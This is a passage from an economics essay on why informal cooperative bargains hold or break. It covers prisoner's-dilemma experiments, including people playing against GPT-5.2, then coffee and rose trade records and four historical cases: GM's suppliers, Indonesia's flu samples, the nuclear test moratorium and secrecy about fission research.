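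The models also showed little sign of cooperating more when the relationship was expected to last longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising δ from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 made no real difference under repetition, and under reputation the models cooperated more when the expected future was shorter. All three values lie above that game's threshold of 0.5, so the test can't show whether the models would stop cooperating below it. Experienced human players do respond to differences within that range. Tewolde and colleagues ran each match-up only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. The leading companies have since released stronger models, which may play differently.

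In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants at two British universities each play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and a δ of 0.8, more than twice the threshold of 0.35. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. One group could not chat with the model, another could chat once before each game, and a third could chat before every round. A fourth group played other people, with a chat before every round.

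Without a chat, participants cooperated with the AI 49% of the time. One conversation before the game raised the rate to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. With a human partner and a chat before every round, the rate was 76%, but the gap between human and AI partners had mostly closed by the last three games. The payoffs and δ were the same throughout, so the conversation must have changed what people expected or felt bound to do. Participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but in the games with a chat before every round, players carried out their threats to punish only half the time.

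When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had usually defected first. This happened in 99.6% of the breakdowns without chat, and in 81.5% and 95% of those in the two versions with chat. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, and about 60% of the time it kept punishing until the game ended. People forgave much sooner. Tit-for-tat was the strategy that best fit GPT-5.2's play in every version of the experiment, so many of its long punishments may have been responses to partners who kept defecting. Anwar and Georgalos tested one model with one set of instructions, and a company could easily give its agent different instructions.

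### Small stakes and short games

The stakes in these experiments were small. Camera and Casari's students earned $29.50 on average for two and a half hours, and the participants in the AI experiment earned £14.89 for less than 40 minutes. Multiplying every payoff by a million would leave the threshold unchanged, and Dal Bó and Fréchette found no sign that the scale of payoffs affected cooperation, but they compared only small sums with slightly larger ones. No participant risked anything like bankruptcy or defeat in war. When being cheated could ruin a company or a state, the nearest laboratory equivalent is probably the treatment with S at −15, where almost nobody risked cooperating.

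The time horizon is even harder to scale up. In these games, a δ of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a computer runs another round within the next minute or so, and the experimenter announces this chance, which is the same for both players. A company has to guess how long its rival will stay in business, how patient the rival's investors are, and whether the executive who reached an understanding will still be there next year. These experiments also tell players the other side's payoffs, so they don't have to discover that a partner's temptation to defect has grown. Real partners may notice only after the breach, so cooperation could break down later and more suddenly than it did in the laboratory.

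In the prisoner's dilemmas described here, both players also had the same payoffs, and when the experimenter changed them, they changed for everyone. The experiments therefore did not test the usual case in business and diplomacy, in which one party gains a better alternative while the other's position stays the same. Most of the players could not leave a bad partner, offer a side payment or propose new terms. Companies and governments can do all of these things, so some bargains that would fail in a laboratory may survive outside it.

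## Trade records from coffee and rose exports

When the world price of coffee jumps, a mill that has already promised its crop at a fixed price could earn more by selling to someone else. Its original buyer has more reason to keep the deal, because the promised coffee is now worth more. One-sided changes like this, which the laboratory experiments left out, are common in trade and can involve hundreds of thousands of dollars. The economist Rocco Macchiavello and his co-authors have measured how exporters and farmers respond to them.

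### Coffee mills that could have delivered

A coffee mill buys ripe cherries from farmers, removes the beans and sells them abroad. Many mills sign a contract with a foreign buyer before the harvest and borrow against it to pay the farmers. The buyer repays the lender when the coffee arrives. In *Strategic Default in the International Coffee Market*, Blouin and Macchiavello studied all 967 loans that one lender made to 272 mills in 24 countries. Buyers and loan officers told them that the contracts are nearly impossible to enforce in court. A mill delivers mainly because it wants to keep its buyer and its lender.

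A mill's default on a contract is forced if the mill can't deliver, perhaps because it has run out of money, and strategic if it could deliver but prefers not to. A harsher penalty may prevent strategic defaults, but it can't make a mill deliver coffee it doesn't have.

To tell them apart, Blouin and Macchiavello compared two kinds of contract that mills sign. About 45% of the contracts fixed the price at signing. The others promised the market price on the delivery date, plus or minus an agreed amount, so a mill gained nothing by switching buyers when the market rose. For each contract, they divided the market price at delivery by the price futures traders had expected when the mill signed. When the market price came in 10% higher than expected, defaults on fixed-price contracts rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Defaults on market-price contracts did not change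 significantly.

This doesn't quite prove that the defaults were strategic, because farmers may charge more when the world price rises, and a mill with a fixed selling price could then run out of money. But mills make most of their payments to farmers during the harvest, and about half of deliveries come later. Blouin and Macchiavello therefore looked at deliveries due after the harvest, around weeks when the price jumped by at least 3%. Among fixed-price contracts, 5.5% of those due in the two weeks before a jump ended in default, compared with about 20% of those due in the two weeks after. These mills had already paid for their coffee, so the higher price could only make them richer. This is the paper's best evidence of strategic default, though it covers only 123 contracts.

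They estimated that between 42% and 59% of defaults on fixed-price contracts were strategic. They calculated the upper figure by subtracting the default rate without an unexpected price rise (6.8%) from the rate after one (14.5%), then dividing by the overall rate of 13%. This assumes that every contract faced an unexpected price rise. If mills would have defaulted on 6.8% of contracts anyway, strategic defaults account for 6.2 of the 13 percentage points, or 48%. Either way, about half of the defaults were strategic. When they traced the defaulting mills years later, nearly all were still in business, which also suggests that many could have delivered.

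If a mill has agreed to sell its coffee for $100,000 and the market value rises to $130,000, it gains $30,000 by defaulting, so it will deliver only if future dealings with the buyer and the lender are worth more than that. Blouin and Macchiavello could not observe the value of these dealings, so they inferred it from each loan's interest rate and type of contract. They estimated that the median relationship was worth 44% of the contract's value. But their calculation assumes that a defaulting mill could also keep the loan, and mills nearly always repaid. Loans ranged from 40% to 70% of the contract's value. Subtracting the loan from the estimate gives an extreme lower bound, at which the median relationship would be worth almost nothing.

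Buyers are less willing to risk a fixed price when a relationship is worth less. Mills with weak relationships therefore tend to sign market-price contracts, which they have little reason to break but which leave them exposed to price swings. So an agreement that is rarely broken may be a weak one, in which the parties promised each other little. Blouin and Macchiavello estimated that the median mill would produce about 20% more if contracts were perfectly enforceable.

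Some mills try to renegotiate first. One buyer said it usually agreed to a higher price when the market rose, because enforcing the contract was almost impossible and it didn't always want to lose the supplier. Buyers still took such requests as a sign that a mill was unreliable.

The main weakness of the study is that the lender's records don't show whether the coffee arrived. Blouin and Macchiavello counted a loan as a default if the lender never got its money back or was still waiting 90 days after the due date. But a mill can pay late for innocent reasons, or cheat its buyer and still repay on time. They got similar results with other warning signs, such as a different buyer repaying the loan. Macchiavello and Miquel-Florensa later ran the same test on mills in Costa Rica and also got similar results.

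### What a rose buyer is worth

Kenyan growers export roses either through the Dutch flower auctions, where the price moves with demand, or directly to a foreign wholesaler at a price that usually stays the same all season. Direct sales depend on trust. Roses spoil quickly, so a buyer could refuse to pay and claim that they arrived in poor condition, and the grower could not prove otherwise. Around Valentine's Day, the auction price climbs well above the agreed one, and the grower is tempted to sell there instead.

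In *The Value of Relationships*, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) used customs records of Kenya's rose exports over four seasons to study 189 relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers. They used the auction price to calculate the least that each relationship could be worth. Suppose an exporter has promised 100,000 roses at 12 cents each and the auction price reaches 20 cents. The exporter could make an extra €8,000 by sending the roses to auction, so if it delivers them to the buyer, the relationship must be worth at least €8,000 to it. Once the roses arrive, the buyer could refuse to pay the €12,000 it owes, so if it pays, the relationship must be worth at least €12,000 to the buyer. These minimums add up to €20,000, the auction value of the roses. A different agreed price would change how the total is split, but not the total itself.

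They calculated this for the week of each season when the promised roses were worth the most. On average, a relationship was worth at least 3.8 times its average weekly revenue. The true value could be much higher, because these exporters resisted the temptation and might have resisted a much larger one.

Some relationships may already be at their limit, in which case a 1% rise in the auction price should force the two sides to trade 1% fewer roses that week to keep the temptation to break the agreement from growing. The estimated fall was 0.94%, with a range of error from about 0.2% to 1.7%. Relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high. The exporters and buyers seem to have dealt with the temptation by trading less, much as the firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model lower their agreed price in a boom.

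Relationships also became more valuable as the number of past shipments grew. Enforcement alone doesn't explain this, since in Levin's theory the best agreement can keep the same terms from the start. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute the increase to buyers gradually learning which exporters are reliable.

### Which buyers got roses during the violence

Ethnic violence broke out in parts of Kenya after a disputed presidential election in December 2007. Exporters in those regions reported that, on average, half of their workers were missing. None of the 74 exporters that Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed had expected the violence. Delivering as promised suddenly cost firms in the affected regions much more, since they might have to hire guards or set up camps for threatened workers.

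Auction sales by exporters in the violent regions fell by about half, while their direct sales fell by only about 16%. Auction prices that month were higher than most direct buyers were paying, so an exporter that cared only about that week's income would have supplied the auctions first.

Exporters kept up deliveries best for buyers with around 500 past shipments, and less well for both newer and older relationships. An exporter has little to lose with a new buyer. With a somewhat older one, it has a valuable relationship and is still proving itself. A very long-standing buyer already trusts the exporter and is likely to forgive a missed delivery. Buyers could not see how hard an exporter had tried, so they could not be sure whether a missed delivery was unavoidable or deliberate, but a long record made it easier to assume it was unavoidable.

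Only about a quarter of the 94 relationships in the violent regions had passed the 500 mark, so the evidence that exporters neglected their oldest buyers comes from about two dozen cases. The customs records also leave out rose variety, which could matter if some varieties were harder to harvest with fewer workers. Macchiavello and Morjaria found no sign of this in the roses' weights, but weight is only a rough guide to variety.

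Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, found that larger firms and those with direct buyers lost less output and fewer workers. This fits the earlier result but does not independently confirm it, since it covers the same violence and two of the same economists worked on it. According to an American Economic Association article, the industry's sales returned to their earlier volume by the next season. But 16 of 94 relationships in the violent regions ended before the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere.

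### More mills and less credit in Rwanda

A new competitor may stay for years, whereas a price jump or an outbreak of violence is temporary. In 2012, Macchiavello and Morjaria surveyed nearly all of Rwanda's 214 coffee mills and five farmers near each mill for *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2020).

Coffee mills and farmers in Rwanda exchange promises that no court will enforce. A mill may give a farmer supplies and loans before the harvest, trusting the farmer to sell it the crop. The farmer may let the mill pay part of the price months later, which helps farmers who have few other ways to save. Mills may also lend money for school fees or emergencies. Each side therefore has a chance to cheat at a different time of year. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who had received deferred payments said that a mill had at some point failed to make one. A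 farmer who doesn't trust the mill to pay later can process the cherries at home and sell the beans when money runs short, but this brings in about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries, compared with 200 from a mill.

A new mill might choose to open near badly run competitors or prosperous farmers, so simply comparing mills with many and few rivals would be misleading. Macchiavello and Morjaria instead used a plan from the early 2000s, in which engineers had listed what makes a good site for a mill, such as a nearby spring and road. Nobody had put the plan into practice, because the map data did not exist. The economists assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of the country. They then compared mills whose surroundings within 5 km were equally suitable, but whose outer rings, 5 to 10 km away, differed in suitability. Mills with a more suitable outer ring had more rivals,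 for reasons that should have had little to do with how well they treated their farmers.

One more rival within 10 km lowered an index of these informal practices by 0.28 standard deviations. Supplies and loans before the harvest, delayed payments, and help afterwards all declined by similar amounts. Mills received fewer cherries, and the timing of deliveries became less predictable. Their processing costs, excluding the cherries, rose by about 7%, and the quality of their coffee fell.

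Farmers lost too, even though more mills were trying to buy their crop. The price they received rose by only about 1%. They sold less of their coffee to mills and processed more at home, and their coffee revenue fell by about 8%, although that estimate is only weakly significant. Farmers near more competing mills were also less satisfied with their work.

A new mill weakens the bargain in two ways. It gives farmers another place to sell after accepting an existing mill's supplies, so that mill becomes less willing to provide supplies. It also cuts the existing mill's profits, which makes the mill more likely to close or change hands, so its promise to pay later is worth less. The second effect can reach farmers who live too far from the new mill to sell to it. Macchiavello and Morjaria found evidence of both effects.

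The result depends on the outer ring affecting mills and farmers only through competition. Roads and coffee trees there could affect them in other ways, but the result held when both were dropped from the scoring. Removing tree density from the scoring and no longer controlling for it near the mill lowered the estimated effect from 0.28 to 0.18. Farmers near more suitable rings did not have better jobs or savings accounts, but that finding comes from a survey taken seven years after the main one.

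Other research has found that competition can increase credit. Ghani and Reed found that it did when a new ice manufacturer entered the market in Sierra Leone, and Fisman and Raturi found that suppliers with monopoly power in five African countries gave less credit. Macchiavello and Morjaria think the difference is that in such markets usually only the supplier gives credit, so rival suppliers can compete by offering more. In Rwanda, both sides have to trust each other. Macchiavello and Morjaria argue in VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* that their warning should also apply to other emerging markets that depend on relational contracts.

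### Large firms with few rivals

In the self-enforcement condition, a jump in the coffee price raises the mill's T for one delivery. The rose records measure the future value that a cheater gives up, which is on the other side of the inequality. The violence temporarily lowered the exporters' R. A new mill in Rwanda raises T and P for the farmers who can reach it, and raises h for everyone who depends on the mill it weakens.

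These effects would probably differ in size for large companies. Rwandan mills had six rivals on average, and the harm from an additional rival was smaller among mills with fewer than four. One more competitor might therefore matter less in an industry with only a few firms. But a company's fallback can also improve without a new competitor, for example when AI replaces a partner.

Defaulting coffee mills could usually find another buyer. A company with only a handful of possible partners may not be able to replace one, so it has more to lose by cheating. But its partners may also find it hard to cut the company off, like the coffee buyer who usually agreed to pay more. The people who decide whether to cheat may not bear the loss. Blouin and Macchiavello point out that a mill's manager might default for personal gain at the owners' expense.

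Mills are also too small to move the world price, so the economists could treat a price jump as an outside event. When a leading AI company releases a new model, it changes its own payoffs and its rivals' at the same time, so it would be much harder to tell whether one company's changed incentives caused cooperation to break down.

These studies are most relevant to the bargain over access to data, which is also an exchange between a supplier and a user. A publisher that licenses its archive for a fixed yearly fee may be tempted to break the deal if the archive suddenly becomes more valuable. A fee that rises with use would reduce that temptation. The studies are less relevant to safety information and restraint, because the parties there compete with each other. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival falls behind, whereas a rose buyer gains nothing when its grower fails to deliver.

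## Four informal arrangements that failed before AI

Four older arrangements each failed at least once: General Motors' dealings with its suppliers, the free exchange of flu viruses, a pause in nuclear testing, and an attempt by physicists to keep uranium research out of print. They left letters, minutes and interviews, which give more detail than loan files and customs records.

### General Motors and its suppliers

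A carmaker can write down the price and dimensions of a part, but it can't easily write down how hard the supplier should work when the design changes shortly before production. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) describes the understanding that Toyota reached with its suppliers to cover such things. The supplier keeps enough engineers to turn a rough specification into a finished part, and fixes problems quickly. Toyota lets the supplier earn a reasonable return and sends help when something goes wrong. Either side can cheat. The supplier can overcharge once Toyota depends on it, and Toyota can force down the supplier's prices once the supplier has paid for the engineers.

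General Motors (GM) came late to this kind of bargain. American carmakers had usually bought each part from as many as six to eight suppliers on one-year contracts, choosing mainly on price. In 1982 GM's executive director for purchasing called in a magazine for an era of mutual trust, but a purchasing agent admitted to the same magazine that the old habit of making vendors fight over a job was hard to drop. Two years later GM wanted suppliers to move into its Buick City complex but gave them no assurance of future orders. Some trust still grew. In Susan Helper's 1989 survey of suppliers, GM scored highest of the three Detroit carmakers on whether suppliers expected it to help them, rather than switch immediately, if a rival made a better offer.

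The arrangement depended almost entirely on the prospect of future orders. Suppliers had no equivalent of the New York diamond dealers' club through which they could together shun a customer who cheated, and few could afford to drop such a large buyer.

GM's incentives changed in 1991, when a recession left its North American business with an operating loss of nearly $5 billion. Its chief executive, Robert Stempel, announced that he would close 21 plants and cut 74,000 jobs. The board still replaced him with Jack Smith, whose new head of purchasing was José Ignacio López. Parts were the obvious place to save. By one later estimate they made up 70% of GM's costs, while direct labour made up only 10%, even including retired workers' pensions and health care. On those figures, a 10% cut in parts prices saves as much as a 70% cut in labour costs. The shortage of cash probably also lowered GM's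 discount factor just as its temptation grew.

López demanded steep price cuts and reopened contracts to new bids. GM also showed suppliers' rivals parts of designs that the suppliers had expected it to keep confidential. The price demands were a harsh form of renegotiation, but a supplier could at least refuse them. Suppliers had made themselves vulnerable by sharing their designs with GM, and they could not undo the disclosure once competitors had seen them.

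The lower prices helped GM immediately, but the damage came later and is harder to measure. By 1993 suppliers again felt that they could not trust GM. Helper and Henderson cite a study of suppliers that sold to both Toyota and an American carmaker. Between 1990 and 1996, the average supplier cut its defects by 50% for Toyota and by 26% for its largest American customer. The difference is a good measure of the value of a trusting relationship, because the same suppliers made both sets of parts. But the study covers other American carmakers too and starts before López arrived, so it doesn't isolate the damage he did.

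GM's market share fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, the year it went bankrupt. The popular explanation is generous union contracts. In 2007 GM's labour cost up to $73 an hour, against about $48 for its Japanese competitors, and its obligations to retired workers came to about $1,600 a car. Helper and Henderson argue that this burden was heavy partly because GM was selling fewer cars, and that in 2000 its cars sold for about $3,000 less than comparable Toyotas and Hondas, a bigger handicap than the retiree costs. They put more weight on GM's difficulty building relationships with workers and suppliers. That seems right, but López was one episode in a decline that had started more than a decade before him. GM's old habits also meant that the bargain he broke was recent and weak.

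No contract or treaty replaced it. Managers who had trained at NUMMI, a California factory that GM ran jointly with Toyota, and at Saturn, GM's own experimental car company, spread the newer way of working through the firm over more than ten years. NUMMI had shown how such trust starts. In 1987 and 1988 the factory was running below 65% of capacity, but Toyota laid off no shop-floor workers and sent them to training classes instead. Toyota had kept a promise when breaking it would have been profitable, which was strong evidence that it could be trusted. Union officials then began to suggest ways of saving money.

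### Influenza viruses

For decades, national laboratories sent flu viruses taken from patients to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Scientists used the samples to track how the viruses spread and changed, and to develop vaccines. Countries kept sending samples because they wanted early warning of dangerous strains and relied on one another's samples to get it. The custom did not settle who could make money from a sample, but few governments had reason to ask who owned a virus as long as no single country's samples were worth much.

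H5N1, the bird flu virus, changed this for Indonesia. By mid-February 2007 the country had 81 human cases and 63 deaths, more deaths than any other country, according to the American Society of International Law. Its viruses were now valuable to vaccine makers. In a study of the dispute, Irwin explains that Indonesia feared companies in rich countries would turn its strains into vaccines and sell them back at prices it could not afford, and that foreign scientists would patent work based on them. Indonesia was giving more than before and expected to get less in return. In the notation used earlier, its R had fallen, though no one had offered it anything to stop sharing.

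Indonesia stopped sending virus samples in December 2006, according to *Indonesia to keep withholding virus samples for now* (2007), a report from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. Whether this was the first breach depends on what the two sides had understood the custom to be. Indonesia accused the WHO of passing its samples to drug companies without permission, which would mean the WHO's network broke the arrangement first. In an article in The Jakarta Post (2008), Indonesian diplomats compared this to lending a bike to someone who repaints it and then tries to sell it back for more. But nobody had written down that the samples were a loan, and if the understanding was that a sample belonged to whoever could use it, Indonesia broke it first.

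The WHO responded mostly with criticism and talks. It could do little else, since no other country could supply Indonesia's viruses and cutting Indonesia out of the network would have left everyone knowing less. In May 2007 Indonesia sent a few samples, which one of its officials called a donation made in the hope of a fairer system, according to the trade publication WATTAgNet (*Indonesia criticised for not sharing H5N1 samples*). That month, WHO member states passed a resolution setting up a group to draft standard terms for sharing. In August a WHO official accused Indonesia of endangering global health, and in November a large meeting failed to agree on any terms. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih, Isfandari and colleagues, 2008), the Indonesian account of the affair, nevertheless describes the November meeting as a turning point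 because participants acknowledged a "breakdown of trust" (reported in CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*).

Indonesia also agreed to supply virus samples to the American company Baxter in return for vaccine technology and expertise, according to Our World Is Not for Sale, a campaign network. This was a better outside option, but Indonesia signed the deal early in 2007, after it had stopped sharing. The deal can't have caused the refusal, though it probably made it easier to keep refusing.

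Critics considered Indonesia's conduct plain hold-up. The Project Syndicate opinion article *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* charged that Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people since 2005. That figure is hard to reconcile with reports that Indonesia was sharing samples until December 2006. The article also made a more damaging charge, that Indonesia had stopped promptly reporting outbreaks and human cases. Worries about vaccine prices can't explain that, because case reports aren't used to make vaccines.

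Throughout the dispute, Indonesia kept publishing the genetic sequences of its viruses through GISAID, a database founded in 2006, even while it withheld samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, said in an interview that appears on BioEd Online that she trusted GISAID because it had a written agreement on what users could do with the data, and that she wanted the same for samples, which had none. This supports Indonesia's side, but the comparison isn't perfect, since laboratories needed the samples to develop vaccines and sequences gave Indonesia less to bargain with.

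In May 2011, about four and a half years after Indonesia's refusal, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It keeps the network but attaches a standard agreement to each transfer of a virus with pandemic potential. Manufacturers that use the network help pay for it, and companies that receive samples commit to providing something in return, such as a share of their vaccines in a pandemic. The Framework covers less than the old custom did because it excludes seasonal flu viruses. Indonesia got much of what it had asked for, which a country without any cases could not have won by refusing to send samples.

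### The nuclear test moratorium

From 1958 to 1961 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty obliged them to. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, traces how this came about. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it was halting its tests and called on the other two to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so it gave up little by stopping. President Eisenhower was furious but interested. He added tests to the American series in case a pause followed, and on 22 August he offered to stop for a year from the opening of talks in Geneva on 31 October.

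The terms of the 1958 nuclear testing moratorium existed only in the governments' public statements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed to test before it began, and the Soviet Union broke it within days, with explosions on 1 and 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. Privately he thought there had been "more testing than thinking" in the weeks before. The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the pause lasted 34 months.

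Public fear of radioactive fallout did much to sustain the testing halt, because whoever resumed first would take the blame. Uncertainty about who would lose from a halt also helped. The American deputy secretary of defense expected it to hurt the United States militarily, while Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, expected it to preserve an American lead. Both sides also thought they could detect most cheating. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a conference in the summer of 1958 where experts from East and West concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT).

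American officials lost that confidence first. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Secretary of State Christian Herter later told colleagues the experts had judged the system largely on data from one underground explosion. In January 1959 Killian told Eisenhower that newer American data put the limit nearer 20 kilotons than five. The United States now wanted many more posts and inspections on Soviet soil, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. Burr and Montford add that the new data had exaggerated the problem, and that telling explosions from earthquakes was easier than American officials came to think. The drop in the officials' estimate of the detection chance, q, was enough to sour the talks, even though q itself had not fallen. By February a senior State Department official was telling a White House meeting that the government no longer expected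 an agreement and aimed to avoid blame for the failure.

Both sides still extended the pause in August 1959. The American extension ran to the end of the year. The Soviet extension had no end date, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Atom Tests* reported the government's promise to test again only if "the Western Powers" did. Eisenhower let the American commitment expire. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he announced on 29 December that the United States considered itself free to test but would give notice first. From 1960 on, the United States was committed only to giving that notice, while the Soviet promise not to test before the West still stood.

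France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by September 1961. It was unclear whether this freed the Soviet Union from its promise, since France was a Western power but had no earlier tests to resume. McDonnell also mentions some extremely small nuclear tests during the pause that broke at least its spirit. The negotiators came close to a partial agreement in the spring of 1960, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have settled the matter collapsed.

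On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over the status of West Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so on 1 September. Time's *Russia* reported at the time that the government blamed the NATO powers, the French tests and West German rearmament. The British Foreign Office pointed out that such tests take a long time to arrange, so the Soviets must have been preparing them while their diplomats were still talking in Geneva.

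American intelligence agencies gave their own explanation a week later in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought that Soviet military leaders had increasingly wanted tests, above all for missile defences. Early in 1961 the Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame, but by July or August it was clear that this would not happen soon. Western firmness over Berlin then gave them a political reason to look dangerous. In late July they probably decided to resume testing, after crews had spent many months preparing the test sites. On this account, the temptation to defect (T) had been growing for years, and the pause lasted as long as it did because each government hoped that the other would break it first.

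That estimate does not list French testing among the Soviet motives, and the four French explosions can hardly have threatened the Soviet Union much, so they were probably more an excuse than a cause. Eisenhower's notice of December 1959 is harder to dismiss as a cause, because it gave Soviet leaders good reason to think that the pause might end any day and to prepare for it. McDonnell attributes the collapse to three simultaneous changes: testing seemed more likely to bring an advantage, leaders thought less about the long term, and cheating seemed easier to hide. His study and the CIA's estimate both look at the Soviet decision from the American side, so their accounts of Moscow's motives are largely inference.

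President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. His *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961) explained that an offer to end all tests that cause fallout would stay open for four more days. He put off atmospheric tests until the following spring. The British government was very reluctant to resume testing, and Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* found no strong lobbying for tests from its generals or scientists. The superpowers nonetheless tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

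The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, which removed the need for inspectors. In April 1959 the United States had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had called the proposal "deceptive to the world". By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the Soviet Union had quarrelled with China, and both superpowers had their new test data. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty stayed in force despite this, but it also made underground testing routine.

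### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

Physicists in the 1930s also had a bargain. Each laboratory published what it found, got the credit, and read what the others had published. In January 1939 news reached New York that German chemists had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist without a job, thought that a splitting atom might release neutrons that would split others, and that such a chain reaction could make a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing openly and agree to keep their findings secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs what followed.

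Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, dismissed the idea with "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi accepted that estimate but answered that 10% is not remote if it means that you may die of it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote tentatively to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose group was the most likely to make the same discovery. He said he might send a cable in some weeks if the Americans decided to withhold their results, and that he hoped it would be unnecessary. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

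Columbia had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Fermi opposed the delay but had agreed to go along with the majority. After the French paper appeared, he saw nothing left to protect. Szilard replied that the French had not yet published the important number, how many neutrons each split atom releases. He argued that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because otherwise the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs.

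At the end of March a friend of Szilard's, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a detailed proposal. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them. The submission date would prove who was first, which addressed the main temptation to publish, getting the credit. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a group in Washington also working on uranium.

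The French cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and soon afterwards cabled that they would publish. Their next paper, on 22 April, put the number of neutrons at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Within weeks, scientists in Germany had written to two government offices about uranium, and a scientist in Britain had warned his government.

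Weart lists several reasons for the refusal. Joliot believed in open science, and his group expected industrial power from uranium long before any bomb. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money, and they doubted that every laboratory would keep silent at the request of two refugees. They had also read an American news agency's mistaken report that a Washington group had already published the result. These explanations come partly from the French scientists' recollections many years later. Joliot's letter of 19 April 1939 is better evidence, although he was defending his refusal. He accepted the principle of a pact, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. He also pointed out that the press had already explained the energy that uranium might release.

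Columbia's decision to publish, after weeks of hesitation, also rested on an error. Szilard had told a physicist in Illinois the results and sworn him to secrecy. Rabi learned that the physicist knew them and took this as proof that they had leaked.

Weart thinks Szilard's plan nearly succeeded. It may not have been that close, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have counted the neutrons on their own. Silence might have delayed them, which was all Szilard could reasonably hope for.

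The cables had failed to stop scientists publishing on fission, but after war began in September 1939, those in France, Britain and Germany stopped, including the French group. In the neutral United States, Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940. He also suggested paying young physicists extra, because those without a reputation gave up more by keeping quiet. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but the physicist who ran the Columbia group persuaded him to agree. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon, and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water.

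In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published a step on the way to plutonium without realising what it was for, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors with a voluntary plan. Authors would send papers on fission to his committee, which would pass the harmless ones and circulate the sensitive ones to a few colleagues. He expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within weeks American fission research had disappeared from print. The government had no part in the plan, though at a meeting in April an admiral had suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

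Breit's scheme was the same as Szilard's, except that it had an administrator. But circumstances had changed, because France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

### How the four compare

| Arrangement | Whose incentives changed | Main cause of failure | Time to a replacement | What replaced it |
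|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM and its suppliers | GM, after its losses of 1991 | Temptation | More than ten years | Informal trust, slowly rebuilt |
| Flu samples | Indonesia, once its samples were valuable and vaccines too expensive | A smaller return, then a better outside option | About four and a half years | Standard written agreements |
| Test moratorium | The Soviet Union, as military demands and the Berlin crisis grew | Temptation | Just under two years | A treaty that left out underground tests |
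| Secrecy about fission | Nobody; the French group had never agreed | A party that never joined | Fourteen months | A voluntary committee with a set procedure |

GM and the Soviet Union broke their arrangements for different reasons. GM needed money quickly and took the designs its suppliers had entrusted to it. The Soviet leaders had long wanted to test nuclear weapons, and gave up waiting for someone else to take the blame for ending the moratorium. A written contract might have protected the suppliers' designs, but no court could have held the Soviet Union to the moratorium or to the 1963 treaty. The treaty lasted because it required less and because each side could check from a distance whether the other was complying.

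Of the four cases, Indonesia's comes closest to a bargain that fades because one side no longer gets enough out of it. Threats had little effect, but a promise of something in return brought the samples back into a common system. Websites that now refuse AI companies' crawlers similarly complain that they get too little in return.

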